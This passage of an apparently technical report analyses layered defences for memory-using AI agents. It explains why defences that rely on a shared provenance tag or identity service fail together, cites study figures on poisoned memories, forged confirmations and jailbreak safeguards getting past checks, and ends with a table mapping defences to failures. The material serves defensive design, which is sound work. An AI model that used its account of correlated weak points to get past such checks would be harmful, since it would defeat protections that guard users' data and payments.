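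A shared provenance tag makes the covariance large. Suppose the tag is wrong in 5% of attacks. The filter and the gate both miss every attack with a wrong tag, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each defence then has a miss rate of

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%

Multiplying the two rates gives about 1%, but the actual rate at which both fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 5.2%

A third or fourth defence that reads the same tag could not bring the rate below 5%. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that running several copies of a server multiplies an attacker's work if each copy has a different password to guess, but adds almost nothing to that work if every copy has the same back door.

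The identity service is another shared point of failure. Namespaces use it to select a memory store, tags use it to record an owner, and the gate uses it to check who may pay. If an attacker logs in as Bob, the system searches Bob's memories, labels the attacker's messages as Bob's and treats the attacker as a user who may pay suppliers. The approval request may also go to the attacker, unless the system sends it to a separate device.

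The PPMF paper measures what happens when such shared information is missing or false. Removing the source from 20% of memories let no attacks through, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. False information was worse for security. Forging 10% of confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and wrongly marking 10% of actions as low-risk let 11.2% through. In both cases the gate worked as designed but relied on false records.

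Defences can fail together even without a shared tag. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of action checks on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

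Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

P_joint is the combined miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two language models together counted as about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the model counted as about 2. Fixed rules therefore added more than a second model did, although Yang could not establish that the rules' errors were fully independent of the model's. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set that mostly covered cloud systems, which they were not designed for.

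No attacker adapted to the defences in Yang's tests, so one who studied both checks might defeat them together more often. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that seven defences against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) failed together more often than independent defences would. The study could not determine whether the defences shared a weakness or some requests were harder for all of them.

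Tests of a whole stack can also leave later layers unmeasured. In *MutMem* (2026), an undefended system retrieved poisoned memories for 94 of 100 targets. Adding signed labels removed them all, leaving none for the final layer to withhold, so that layer's value as a backup is unknown. Researchers would have to make the labels fail deliberately to measure it.

An extra layer of defence helps more if it relies on different evidence from the other layers. For example, confirming an account number with the bank doesn't depend on the memory's provenance tag, so it can catch a mislabelled web page. The check adds less if the bank's contact details came from the same page.

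### Which failures each defence addresses

The ratings below assume that each defence works as designed. A policy gate stops poisoned or laundered content only if the resulting action passes through it, its rules cover the affected detail and the tag is still correct. Independent confirmation means checking a reliable second source or asking the current user what they intended. It helps against a compromised trusted source only if the company requires it even for information labelled as trusted.

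| Failure | Separate memory for each user | Write checks | Tags used in ranking or shown to the model | Policy gate that reads tags | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another user's data reaches the agent | Stopped | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched |
| One user's harmless rule misleads another | Stopped | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced |
| Poison from the user's own session causes an action | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced | Stopped | Reduced |
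| Laundered content causes an action | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Stopped | Reduced |
| A false fact changes only the agent's advice | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced |
| A compromised trusted source supplies false data | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |
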